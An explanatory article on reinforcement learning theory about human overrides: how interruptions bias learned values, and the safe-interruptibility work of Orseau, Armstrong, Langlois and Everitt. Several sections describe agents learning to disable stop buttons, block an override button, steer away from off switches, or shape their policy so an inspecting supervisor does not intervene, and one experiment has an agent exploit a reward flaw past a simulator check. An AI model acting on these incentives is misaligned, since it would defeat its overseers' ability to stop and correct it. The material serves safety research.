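# Human overrides and the learned reward: corrupted reward channels and decoupled feedback

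## What are overrides, rewards and universal agents?

An override, or interruption, is a human intervention that replaces the action an artificial agent chose with another action or policy. For example, a safety driver overrides a self-driving car by taking the wheel. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to higher numerical rewards. An override prevents an unwanted action, but it also changes the data from which the agent learns. The second effect worries safety researchers because an agent that draws the wrong lesson from overrides may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the stop button, or may misjudge what its designers want.

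### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that signals how well the agent is doing. The record of past actions, observations and rewards is called the history. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean giving up some reward now for more later. It starts without knowing how the environment works or which actions lead to reward, and must learn this from the history.

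The example here is a warehouse robot, with rewards taken from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more to its designers, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for each box it carries and 0.6 for each step of sorting. It earns 0 for the walk outside. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that once the robot is in the yard, it can stay there and bring one box to the door at every step.

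This description is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of the field. An MDP has a set of states (inside, outside), a set of actions (sort, go outside, carry), a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. "Always sort" and "go outside and keep carrying" are two policies for the robot.

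The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ times its face value. This keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it sets how far ahead the agent looks. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a robot that sorts forever has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. A robot already outside that carries forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going outside takes one step without reward, so from inside, going out to carry forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than sorting. A more shortsighted robot with γ = 0.5 would sort, because sorting is then worth 1.2 and going outside only 1. In any finite MDP, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and such a policy is called optimal.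 *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this standard result among its preliminaries.

Most learning algorithms estimate the value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s, a). This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. The 9 above is one such estimate. Stepping outside earns no immediate reward, so the 9 comes entirely from what the robot expects to happen afterwards. An event in the yard can therefore change the robot's estimate for a decision it makes indoors.

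Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in which policy's value they estimate. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including any random moves it makes to explore. The standard example is Sarsa, which updates its estimate for one step using the action the agent actually takes at the next. An off-policy method estimates the value of one policy, usually the optimal one, while the agent follows another. The standard example is Q-learning, which updates its estimate using the highest-valued action available at the next step, whether or not the agent takes it.

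This difference matters when a human can change which action comes next. However, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not reliably predict how it responds to such changes.

### Bayesian learners and AIXI

Algorithms such as Q-learning typically need to visit every state many times, and they need the current state to contain everything relevant to the next one. Neither condition holds for a robot on an ordinary street, because some of its mistakes are irreversible and it can't see much of what matters. Theorists who want to drop these assumptions often turn to Bayesian reinforcement learning.

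A Bayesian agent begins with a class of candidate environments. Each candidate, written ν, is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow which actions, and it may depend on the whole history. The agent gives every candidate a prior weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights summing to 1. After a history h it multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observations and rewards in h, then rescales:

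w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

The results are the posterior weights. The Bayesian mixture, written ξ, is the average of all the candidates' predictions, weighted by these posterior weights. The agent plans as if the mixture were the world and follows the policy with the highest value under it.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the weather, one in which it rains on half of all days and one in which it rains on a tenth of them, each with a starting weight of ½. The mixture then gives a 0.30 chance of rain. After one rainy day, the weights are 5 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and the forecast for the next day rises to about 0.43. The weights change again with each further day, and if one of the two hypotheses is true, the forecasts settle on the true probability.

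This calculation does not depend on who picked the actions, because it takes the actions as given and counts only the environment's responses to them as evidence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that the posterior over environments does not depend on the policy that produced the history, provided that the policy gave each action in it a nonzero probability. They use this in a design where a human mentor takes over for whole episodes, and the agent updates its beliefs about the environment from those episodes just as it does from its own.

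The agent still sees responses only to the actions it takes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value if the true environment is in its class. There is no such guarantee for actions it never takes. A robot that wrongly estimates the yard to be worthless may stay inside and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

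AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the case where the class contains all computable environments, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. (The formal class is slightly wider and includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) The prior favours simple environments by giving each one a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Ten extra bits of description cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest value under the resulting mixture. An agent that learns and plans over all computable environments in this way is a universal agent.

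*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Another agent may well do better in any single environment.

No computer can run AIXI. Calculating the mixture exactly would require knowing what every program will eventually output, and no algorithm can work that out in general, because some programs run forever without producing anything. An algorithm can approach the mixture from below, but no algorithm can approach the agent itself this way, a contrast that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes from Leike's thesis. Leike also showed that AIXI's policy is not limit computable, meaning that no algorithm produces a sequence of guesses that is sure to settle on it. There are algorithms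 whose guesses settle on a policy within any chosen margin of AIXI's value, but they don't indicate when the guesses have settled.

Theorists use AIXI anyway because it gives them something exact to reason about. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on machine intelligence, and say it relates to working systems as thermodynamics relates to engine design. AIXI is useful for studying overrides because it has unlimited computation and applies Bayes' rule without error, so faster hardware or more careful inference will not fix a learning problem that persists in AIXI.

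AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. Leike showed that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make the agent misbehave drastically. AIXI is also not computable, so its hypotheses exclude AIXI itself and any world that contains it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is in their class of hypotheses. This matters for overrides because they act on the agent's own choice of action, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out.

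### Overrides, reward corrections and shutdowns

To define an override, we need to distinguish the chosen action, which the agent's policy selects, from the executed action, which is actually carried out. In an ordinary MDP they are the same. Langlois and Everitt extend the MDP with a function that gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The ordinary MDP is the special case where this probability equals π(a | s). Their model also covers worn-out motors and random exploration, but "override" here always means a human intervention.

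Orseau and Armstrong describe the human's side as a policy of its own, which temporarily takes the agent's place. Writing p(h) for the probability that an override takes hold after history h, and π_INT for the policy that the human imposes, the executed actions follow

p(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − p(h)) · π(a | h)

In the warehouse example, it rains about half the time. When rain catches the robot outside, a person quickly shuts it down and carries it in. The robot had chosen to carry a box, but the person's intervention in effect replaces that action with "stop and return inside", which earns a reward of 0. The robot then resumes its own policy.

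Unlike an override, a reward correction changes the reward the robot learns from, and therefore its task, without interfering with its actions. For example, an operator who finds the robot earning a full point for crushed boxes might lower the reward for those to 0.2. In the rain, nobody alters the reward function, and the robot gets 0 because it delivered nothing. Orseau and Armstrong separate the two problems by assuming that the operator has already designed a correct reward function. They credit Nate Soares and colleagues with an earlier method for making agents indifferent to a later change in their utility functions, which is closer to the problem of reward correction.

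Unlike permanent shutdown, overrides are temporary and recur, so the agent has many chances to learn from them. An agent can't learn from a permanent shutdown because it never runs again, so the open question is whether it will act beforehand to prevent one. The person in the rain switches the robot off, but this counts as an override because the robot starts again indoors and goes on learning.

### Distorted value and distorted evidence

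An override can mislead a learner in two ways, and the arguments about how to handle overrides depend on which one is involved.

It can distort the estimated value of actions while the reward function is correct. Suppose that each step in the yard carries an even chance of rain and an override, and that the robot goes back to sorting once it is inside. If the robot estimates values from what actually happens to it, the value V of being outside satisfies

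V = ½(1 + 0.9V) + ½(0 + 0.9 × 6)

which gives about 5.8. The value of going outside is then 0.9 times that, or about 5.2, where it was 9 without overrides. Sorting is still worth 6, so the robot learns to stay in. Every reward it received was accurate. The error, from the designers' point of view, is in the forecast of future reward, which counts the human's interventions as part of the task.

The other distortion affects the evidence about what the true reward is. True reward is the reward that the designers intend, and observed reward is the signal that reaches the agent from a sensor, a program or a person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the two differ. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a small lagoon and hit the same targets again and again. Its observed reward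 was high, but its true reward was zero because it lost every race. Taking more observations averages out random noise in a reward signal, but not a systematic error. If a faulty sensor reports 0.9 in a state whose true reward is 0, a thousand more readings will still average 0.9.

An override can produce this kind of misleading evidence if the agent is unsure what its designers value. If an operator keeps bringing a robot in from the yard just to keep it dry, the robot might infer that carrying boxes has a low true reward. This mistake is about the goal itself, so it would remain even if the robot could perfectly predict the results of each action.

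Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study the first distortion. They assume the reward function is correct and look for learners that come to act as if no further override will occur, a property they call safe interruptibility. Everitt and colleagues (2017) study the second, using a corruption function that turns true rewards into observed ones. Their opening examples are software bugs, faulty sensors and misread supervisors, so applying their results to overrides requires the further step of treating the override itself as one of the signals that can mislead. A remedy for the first distortion does not automatically fix the second. A learning rule that disregards overrides can repair a distorted value estimate when the underlying rewards are sound, but with corrupted rewards it would accurately estimate the value of pursuing the wrong objective.

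## How can an override distort what an agent learns about reward?

The error an override causes depends on how the training software records the override in the agent's data. The software may keep it as an ordinary event in the task, mark it as the end of an episode, delete the episode that contains it, or log it under the action the person imposed. Each method can lead the agent to the wrong choice even when every reward is accurate, as in the examples that follow.

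### The override becomes part of the task

In the warehouse, shutdowns in the rain pushed the discounted value of going outside below that of sorting. The same bias appears in the average reward per step, which involves no discounting. In dry weather, a robot that stays in the yard earns an average reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.6 for sorting. With overrides, each step in the yard has an even chance of ending in a shutdown, so a visit lasts two steps on average, one that delivers a box and one that ends with the robot back indoors. Walking out again takes a third step, so the robot averages only 1/3 per step, well below the 0.6 for sorting.

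The example works only if the robot can keep carrying while it is outside. If every delivery brought the robot back indoors, a round trip would earn 1 over two steps, or 0.5 per step. Sorting would then be the better job even in dry weather, and the robot would have no preference for carrying that the overrides could reverse.

Even infrequent overrides can distort what the agent learns. If a shutdown happens with probability p at each step in the yard, the average is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which drops below 0.6 once p exceeds 1/4.

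Overrides can take away much of the reward an agent would otherwise earn. In a small experiment in *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) put an agent in a grid where it earns 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes presses a button that moves the agent away from the goal. An agent that had finished learning before the overrides began earned 5,655 points in a trial, compared with the 9,967 it would have earned without them. The grid allows the agent to disable the button, and an agent that is still learning could recover much of that difference by doing so.

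One possible repair is to give the agent extra reward for each override. Orseau and Armstrong trace this idea to Armstrong's earlier proposal for "compensatory rewards". Riedl and Harrison answer that the right amount is hard to compute. In the warehouse example, if each shutdown brings an extra reward c, the robot's average reward outside becomes (1 + c)/3. Below c = 0.8, the robot still sorts. Between 0.8 and 2, it goes out to carry boxes but would still gain by preventing shutdowns. Above 2, it would gain by provoking them. Only c = 2 exactly offsets the lost delivery and the walk back, and an operator in a more complicated environment would rarely know the right value.

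The alternative is to change the learning rule so that the agent estimates future reward from the action its own policy would choose next, whatever action the person imposes. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, though not the usual form of Sarsa, converges to the policy that would be best without overrides. This result requires the log to record the action that was executed. If the log lists "carry box" for a step on which a person switched the robot off and took it indoors, the zero reward is included in the average for carrying, and Q-learning becomes biased too.

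### The override counts as the end of an episode

Training often runs in episodes, and the software resets the environment after each one. Within an episode, many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means they update the value of one state using their current estimate for the next. After a reward r and a move to state s′, they shift the old estimate towards r + γV(s′). At the end of an episode they use r alone, because no more reward is coming. If the software records an override as the end of an episode, the algorithm treats all the reward that would have followed as zero.

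Take the robot that carries boxes forever in dry weather, whose value in the yard is 10. Suppose that after one step in ten, on average, a person stops it for an inspection, and the log marks an ending there. The robot has already received its reward for that step, so the estimate satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V

which gives about 5.3. Going outside then appears to be worth 4.7, less than the 6 for sorting. An inspection after more than one step in 18 is enough to reverse the choice. The robot could resume carrying after every inspection and lose almost nothing, but the bookkeeping would still make the yard look poor.

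*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies this error in episodes cut short by a time limit. Its remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, uses r alone as the target only when the environment itself ends the task. At every other step, including the last one before a timeout, the target is r + γV(s′). For the inspected robot, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate stays correct.

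The first test uses a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move costs 1 point and every episode stops after three steps. By the paper's formula, a learner that treats the timeout as a real ending values a cell two moves from the 50-point goal at about 31, but the correct value without a time limit is about 47.5. The error compounds with each further move, and this learner always heads for the nearest goal. With bootstrapping, it learns to head for the more valuable one. In a harder test with a simulated one-legged robot, the corrected algorithm trained on 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the correction, especially for two simulated walkers that often reached the time limit.

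Pardo and colleagues state that the method is valid for any cause of early termination, so it should also work for overrides, with future reward estimated from the state where the person stepped in. That estimate must be reliable, but if a person always stops a robot at the same ledge, the robot never sees what lies beyond it, and bootstrapping uses a guess. The method is also wrong for a task that really ends at a deadline. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input, so that it can learn that no reward follows the deadline.

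Switching off learning during an override may not avoid the problem. Riedl and Harrison point out that if this amounts to ending the trial, the trial earns less reward. An agent that happens to block the way to the override button then gets a longer trial and more reward, so it learns to do this again, even if it has no representation of the button. They propose connecting the agent to a simulation of its task during the override, while the operator moves the physical robot. The agent then keeps receiving rewards, and the algorithm doesn't have to estimate them. But the simulation must be about as hard as the real task, since an easier one would give the agent a reason to seek overrides.

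### Deleting episodes that contain an override

Both kinds of record lower the estimated value of actions that lead to overrides. Discarding the affected episodes to avoid this can make the estimate too high.

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a kerb, and the road is equally likely to be clear or dangerous. Crossing gives a reward of 1 if the road is clear and 0 if it is dangerous, while waiting gives 0.7. The average reward for crossing is 0.5, so the robot should wait. An overseer stops every dangerous crossing partway. In 100 attempts, about 50 succeed and the overseer stops the rest. If the software deletes the stopped episodes, every remaining crossing has a reward of 1, so the robot estimates the value of crossing at 1 and crosses.

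These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism comes from a 2016 forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In the post's example, the agent chooses between an action worth γ/2 and another worth γ/3. The second action sometimes leads to a state where an override always occurs. Deleting the overridden episodes leaves only those that took the more rewarding branch, which doubles the estimate for that action to 2γ/3. The action then looks like the better choice, so the agent enters the override state more often than before.

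At the kerb, a more vigilant overseer makes the estimate worse. If the overseer stops a share q of the dangerous crossings, the episodes that remain after deletion average 1/(2 − q). The average is 0.5 when the overseer stops none and exceeds 0.7 when the overseer stops more than four in seven. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the software selects the new ones in the same way.

Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, analyses a method that reweights episodes instead of deleting them. Each episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the agent's own policy, divided by their probability under the policy the agent followed, overrides included. Suppose the overseer stops 90% of the 50 dangerous crossings. The five that go ahead each count ten times, so the estimate is (50 × 1 + 5 × 10 × 0)/100 = 0.5, which is correct. If the overseer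 stops all 50, no dangerous crossings are left to reweight, so the method requires that any action the agent's policy might take has some chance of going ahead.

An agent may still learn the wrong values even if it always has some chance of not being overridden. Armstrong constructs a case where the probability of following the agent's own policy at a critical state falls as 1/(n log n) in the n-th episode. Every possible episode still occurs infinitely often, but the rare ones have such large weights that the estimate never converges to the right value. He also proves that a probability of 1/log n is enough for it to converge, as long as the agent's own policy can reach every state and action. At that rate, the overseer would still have to allow about 7% of dangerous crossings after a million episodes. That might be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real road, where the overseer is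 there to prevent them.

The guarantee also assumes that overrides occur independently at each state. A person who steps in exactly once per episode, at one of two states, violates this assumption. Training then never includes an episode without an override, however long it runs. Armstrong shows that estimates can be wrong even when the chance of an override at each of the two states is only one half.

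### An overseer who sees more than the agent

The same mistake can happen even when the software deletes nothing. Suppose the danger is a car behind a bend that the overseer can see but the robot can't. The overseer stops each dangerous attempt before it begins, so the robot stays at the kerb and receives the 0.7 for waiting. The log correctly records the executed action, so these attempts appear under "stop". All the entries under "cross" come from a clear road and have a reward of 1. The robot again estimates the reward for crossing at 1, although the average would be 0.5 if nobody intervened.

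Logging the executed action was right in the warehouse, but here it creates the bias, and logging the chosen action would not fix it. Half the entries under "cross" would then have a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0.7. Their average, 0.85, is the correct value of attempting to cross while the overseer is watching, and it still exceeds the 0.7 for waiting. The robot would in effect be relying on the overseer as a sensor, which Langlois and Everitt warn against when a supervisor is present during training but not after deployment. Neither log leads to 0.5, because neither contains the result of a dangerous crossing.

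Learning rules that ignore overrides do not solve this problem either. In their proofs for ordinary learners, Orseau and Armstrong let the chance of an override depend on the current state, which the agent observes, and they say the framework would still hold if that chance depended on the past. Neither case covers an override prompted by a car that only the overseer can see.

One remedy is to give the robot the missing information, for instance by recording "car behind the bend" as part of the state, so that it stops applying its good experience of clear roads to dangerous ones. It still needs a reward value for crossing in front of a car, which could come from a simulator or from the overseer's judgement of what would have happened. If the overseer enters 0 for each of the 50 stopped attempts, the average returns to 0.5, which is accurate only if the overseer was right about all of them.

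When nobody can record the reason for an override, a learner might instead model the person's decision to step in. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human interventions, models the chance of an intervention as depending on what the person expects the robot to do, which actions the person would prefer, and how much effort it takes to step in. Such a model would give the robot grounds to treat a stopped crossing differently from an ordinary wait, though it wouldn't reveal the hidden car.

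### When discarding data is harmless

Discarding data can sometimes remove a bias rather than cause one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) identifies such a setting, in which several agents learn side by side and an override of one can mislead another. In the paper's opening example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and costs them reward, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when he needs to.

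Suppose two agents play a game in which each picks 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but explores by picking at random on 20% of its turns, so it plays 0 on 10% of turns. The first agent therefore earns 0.1 on average when it plays 0. If a person then overrides the second agent on 90% of turns, forcing it to play 1, it plays 0 on only 1% of turns, and the first agent's average for playing 0 falls to 0.01. If the first agent sees only its own actions, it can't tell that an override caused the drop.

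El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal that shows every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was under an override. The agents then discard the steps with overrides. In the game, this leaves only the steps on which both agents followed their own policies, so the first agent's average returns to 0.1. It has less data to learn from, but the overrides no longer affect what it learns from the remaining data.

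The proof depends on one condition. Write x for the state, a for the executed actions of all the agents, r for the reward, y for the next state, and Θ for whether an override occurred. The condition is

P(Θ | x, a, r, y) = P(Θ | x, a)

In other words, once we know the state and the actions, knowing the outcome gives us no further information about whether there was an override. Discarding overridden steps then removes good and bad outcomes at the same rate, so their proportions stay the same. The guarantee also requires enough steps without overrides for the agents to keep exploring every state and action.

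Random inspections at the kerb would meet the condition. If a person tosses a coin to decide whether to stop each attempt, about 25 clear and 25 dangerous crossings remain out of 100, and the average is still 0.5. An overseer who stops only the dangerous attempts violates the condition, because an override then shows that the crossing would have failed. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the agents observe the full state, which rules out a car that only the overseer can see.

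The effect of an override also depends on how much of the record the software discards. The pruning rule removes only the steps on which an override happened. In the forum post, the software deletes the whole episode, including the earlier step that led into the dangerous state. That step had no override, and it is the evidence that the action is risky. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite the post's example and point out that if the software removes every transition into a particular state, the agent learns that it can never end up there.

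| Route | Direction of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent counts overrides as part of the task | Too low for actions that lead to overrides (carrying averages 1/3 per step instead of 1) | Log the executed action, and estimate future reward from the action the agent's own policy would choose next |
| The log marks an override as the end of an episode | Too low for states where overrides happen (5.3 instead of 10 in the yard) | Bootstrap from the state where the override began |
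| The software deletes episodes that contain an override | Too high for actions that risk an override (1 instead of 0.5 for crossing) | Keep and reweight the episodes, which requires that some risky actions go ahead |
| The overseer acts on hidden danger, and the log files stopped attempts under "stop" | Too high for the action the overseer stops (1 instead of 0.5 for crossing) | Record the danger as part of the state, and get the missing outcomes from a simulator or the overseer |

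## Can an agent learn as if overrides will not happen again?

The warehouse robot stayed indoors because its learning rule counted overrides as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong worked out the conditions under which Q-learning avoids this problem, which include letting some overrides fail. They also changed one term in Sarsa's update rule so that Sarsa avoids it.

### The interruption operator

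Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme as a triple ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. For example, it might return 1 when an operator presses a remote control or a detector finds the robot at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise. The number θ, also from 0 to 1, caps the probability of an override and can change over time. The interruption policy π_INT determines the actions during the override, such as stepping back from the edge.

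After a history h, an override takes hold with probability θI(h), drawn afresh at every step. The interruption operator, INT^θ, puts this probability in place of p(h) in the earlier formula for executed actions, and so turns the agent's own policy π, called the base policy, into the policy that runs:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) · π(a | h)

When θ = 0, the agent follows its base policy everywhere, and when θ = 1, it always follows the interruption policy wherever I = 1.

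The scheme is part of the agent. θ and I describe the probability that the agent switches policies once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it. The switch changes the agent's behaviour but not its observations, so the record looks as if the agent had decided to step back from the cliff. Dragging the robot away by hand fits this description only if the software can record the drag as the robot's own movement.

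The stop button has to fail sometimes so that the agent can explore, as we saw with the robot that a person always stops at the same ledge. So θ has to stay below 1 during learning. It also has to approach 1, or the operator would never gain reliable control.

The two requirements limit how fast θ can rise. Suppose the agent explores by picking one of its m actions at random with probability ε. In a state where I equals 1, the agent can take an action that the interruption policy never takes only when the override fails, and it does so with probability at least ε(1 − θ)/m. Orseau and Armstrong let both ε and 1 − θ shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts the visits to the state. The product shrinks as 1/n, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. If 1 − θ shrank as 1/n with the same ε, the corresponding sum would be finite,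 and the agent might stop trying some action after a few attempts.

With the constants set to 1, the button fails on 10% of presses at the hundredth visit to a state and on 1% at the ten-thousandth. They also prove that a schedule depending only on the time t is sufficient. Under this schedule, θ rises as 1 − 1/log t, so the failure rate falls as slowly as in Armstrong's result on reweighted episodes. They leave open whether θ can grow faster without losing the guarantee.

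Designers can avoid these failures by training the agent without overrides and adding the button afterwards, with θ = 1. The finished policy no longer changes, so overrides can't bias it. The construction is meant for an agent that keeps learning while people supervise it.

### What safe interruptibility requires

To state the goal exactly, let the agent run under INT^θ(π) up to time t, with all the overrides that this involves, and call the resulting history h_t. Now suppose that overrides stop for good. From that point we can compare the value of the base policy π with the value of the optimal policy π*. The base policy is asymptotically safely interruptible if, with probability 1,

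V^π*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some sequence of θ that tends to 1. Orseau and Armstrong also define a weak version, in which only the gap's average over time has to vanish. An agent that meets the weak version may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Both policies start from the same history. If an override has left the robot in a ditch, the optimal policy also starts from the ditch, which keeps the comparison fair in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The definition sets no limit on how long the agent takes to improve, and it does not count the reward lost during the overrides.

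Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show the problem with seeking the agent that earns the most reward given that overrides occur. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a would give 1 again, but an override forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

Without overrides, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The agent should take a. Now let overrides take hold on at least half of the visits to state 2. The first step still pays 1. The second pays at most 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, even if no more overrides happen, so the total can't exceed

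1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

More overrides do happen, so the true value is lower. An agent that takes overrides into account therefore stays in state 1 and gets 1.8. It never enters state 2, so nobody overrides it again, and at every step it gets 0.2 less than it could without overrides. The average gap also stays at 0.2, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition.

This agent is right about reward, because 1.8 is the most it can get while the overrides continue. A safely interruptible agent earns less because it plans as if nobody will step in, even though people have done so before, and enters state 2 every time. Its designers accept the lower reward because they want it to do the task and stay where they can stop it.

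### The term that lets the override in

Q-learning, Sarsa and the modified version, Safe Sarsa, all bootstrap. After an action a in state s leads to reward r and state s′, they shift the old estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · target

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift. The algorithms differ only in the action they use to value the next state.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action |
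|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate in s′ |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The action executed in s′, which an override may have imposed |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | A fresh draw from the base policy in s′ |

Under overrides, and once exploration has died away, Sarsa's target is on average

r + γ E[θI(s′) · Q(s′, a_INT) + (1 − θI(s′)) · max Q(s′, a′)]

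where a_INT is an action drawn from the interruption policy. The override enters the estimate through the term θI(s′) · Q(s′, a_INT). Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have no such term.

The two-state example shows the effect within a single update. The agent starts with the correct values for a world without overrides. In state 2, action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In state 1, a is worth 2, and taking b once before returning to the best policy is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. If the agent takes a in state 1 and an override then forces b in state 2, Q-learning's target for a in state 1 is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but Sarsa's is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the visits to state 2 end in an override, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is below the 1.9 for b, so Sarsa begins to rank b, which keeps the agent in state 1, above a.

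As in the warehouse, Q-learning also needs the log to list the reward of 0 under b, the executed action.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The proofs assume a finite MDP in which the agent can reach every state from every other, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and enough exploration under the override schedule. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible. These methods adjust a policy directly according to its results and may have no next-action term for a designer to replace.

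### What the learner is trying to solve

Some supervisors look at more than the agent's current situation, for example by running its policy in a simulator before letting it act, or by inspecting the neural network that produces its actions. Langlois and Everitt cover such cases by letting the probability that an action is executed, P_A(a | π, s), depend on the whole policy π, including what it would do in other states. The interruption operator is a special case of this function. They call an MDP with such a function a modified-action MDP, π the virtual policy, and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

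In an ordinary MDP, there are several equivalent ways to specify the policy that a learning algorithm should find. They stop being equivalent when something modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt compare four:

- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the world as it is, overrides included. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and move towards those that score well, have this objective.
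- **Bellman optimality** defines the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. P_A appears nowhere in this definition, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Q-learning has this objective.
- **Virtual policy value** uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, and has the same solution as Bellman optimality. The corresponding algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, uses the same kind of target as Safe Sarsa.
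- **Empirical policy value** uses the next action that is executed. It belongs to ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa.

The empirical objective accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. It sometimes has no solution. In one constructed example, a supervisor blocks a high-reward action only if the policy picks it with certainty. The action has the highest value under a policy that sometimes picks something else, but a low value under the policy that always picks it, so no policy is optimal according to the values estimated under it.

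The objectives also create different incentives. An agent can avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are less likely, for instance by disabling an off switch beforehand. It can also shape its policy so that a supervisor who inspects it sees no reason to step in. Reward maximisation encourages both, the empirical objective encourages only the steering, and the other two encourage neither.

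*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) attributed such differences to whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy, since it estimates the value of its current policy, yet it converges to the same answer as off-policy Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but their answers differ from that one and from each other.

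A convergence theorem by Langlois and Everitt shows why the divide does not answer the question. The theorem covers the general update rule with any method of choosing the next action in the target. If the method converges over time, its value equation has a solution, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, then the estimates converge to that solution. The policy that gathers the data affects which estimates change and how often, but it affects their final values only through the method of choosing the next action. For an algorithm of this type, we therefore need to know whether an override could have imposed the next action in its target.

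The objectives lead to different behavior in an experiment with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulator or in reality, but a tenth of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In the simulator, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the rewards for the same actions are 2 and 3. Whenever the agent is in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulator. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which gives a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each produced the same outcome every time. The averages in the table follow from these rewards.

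| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

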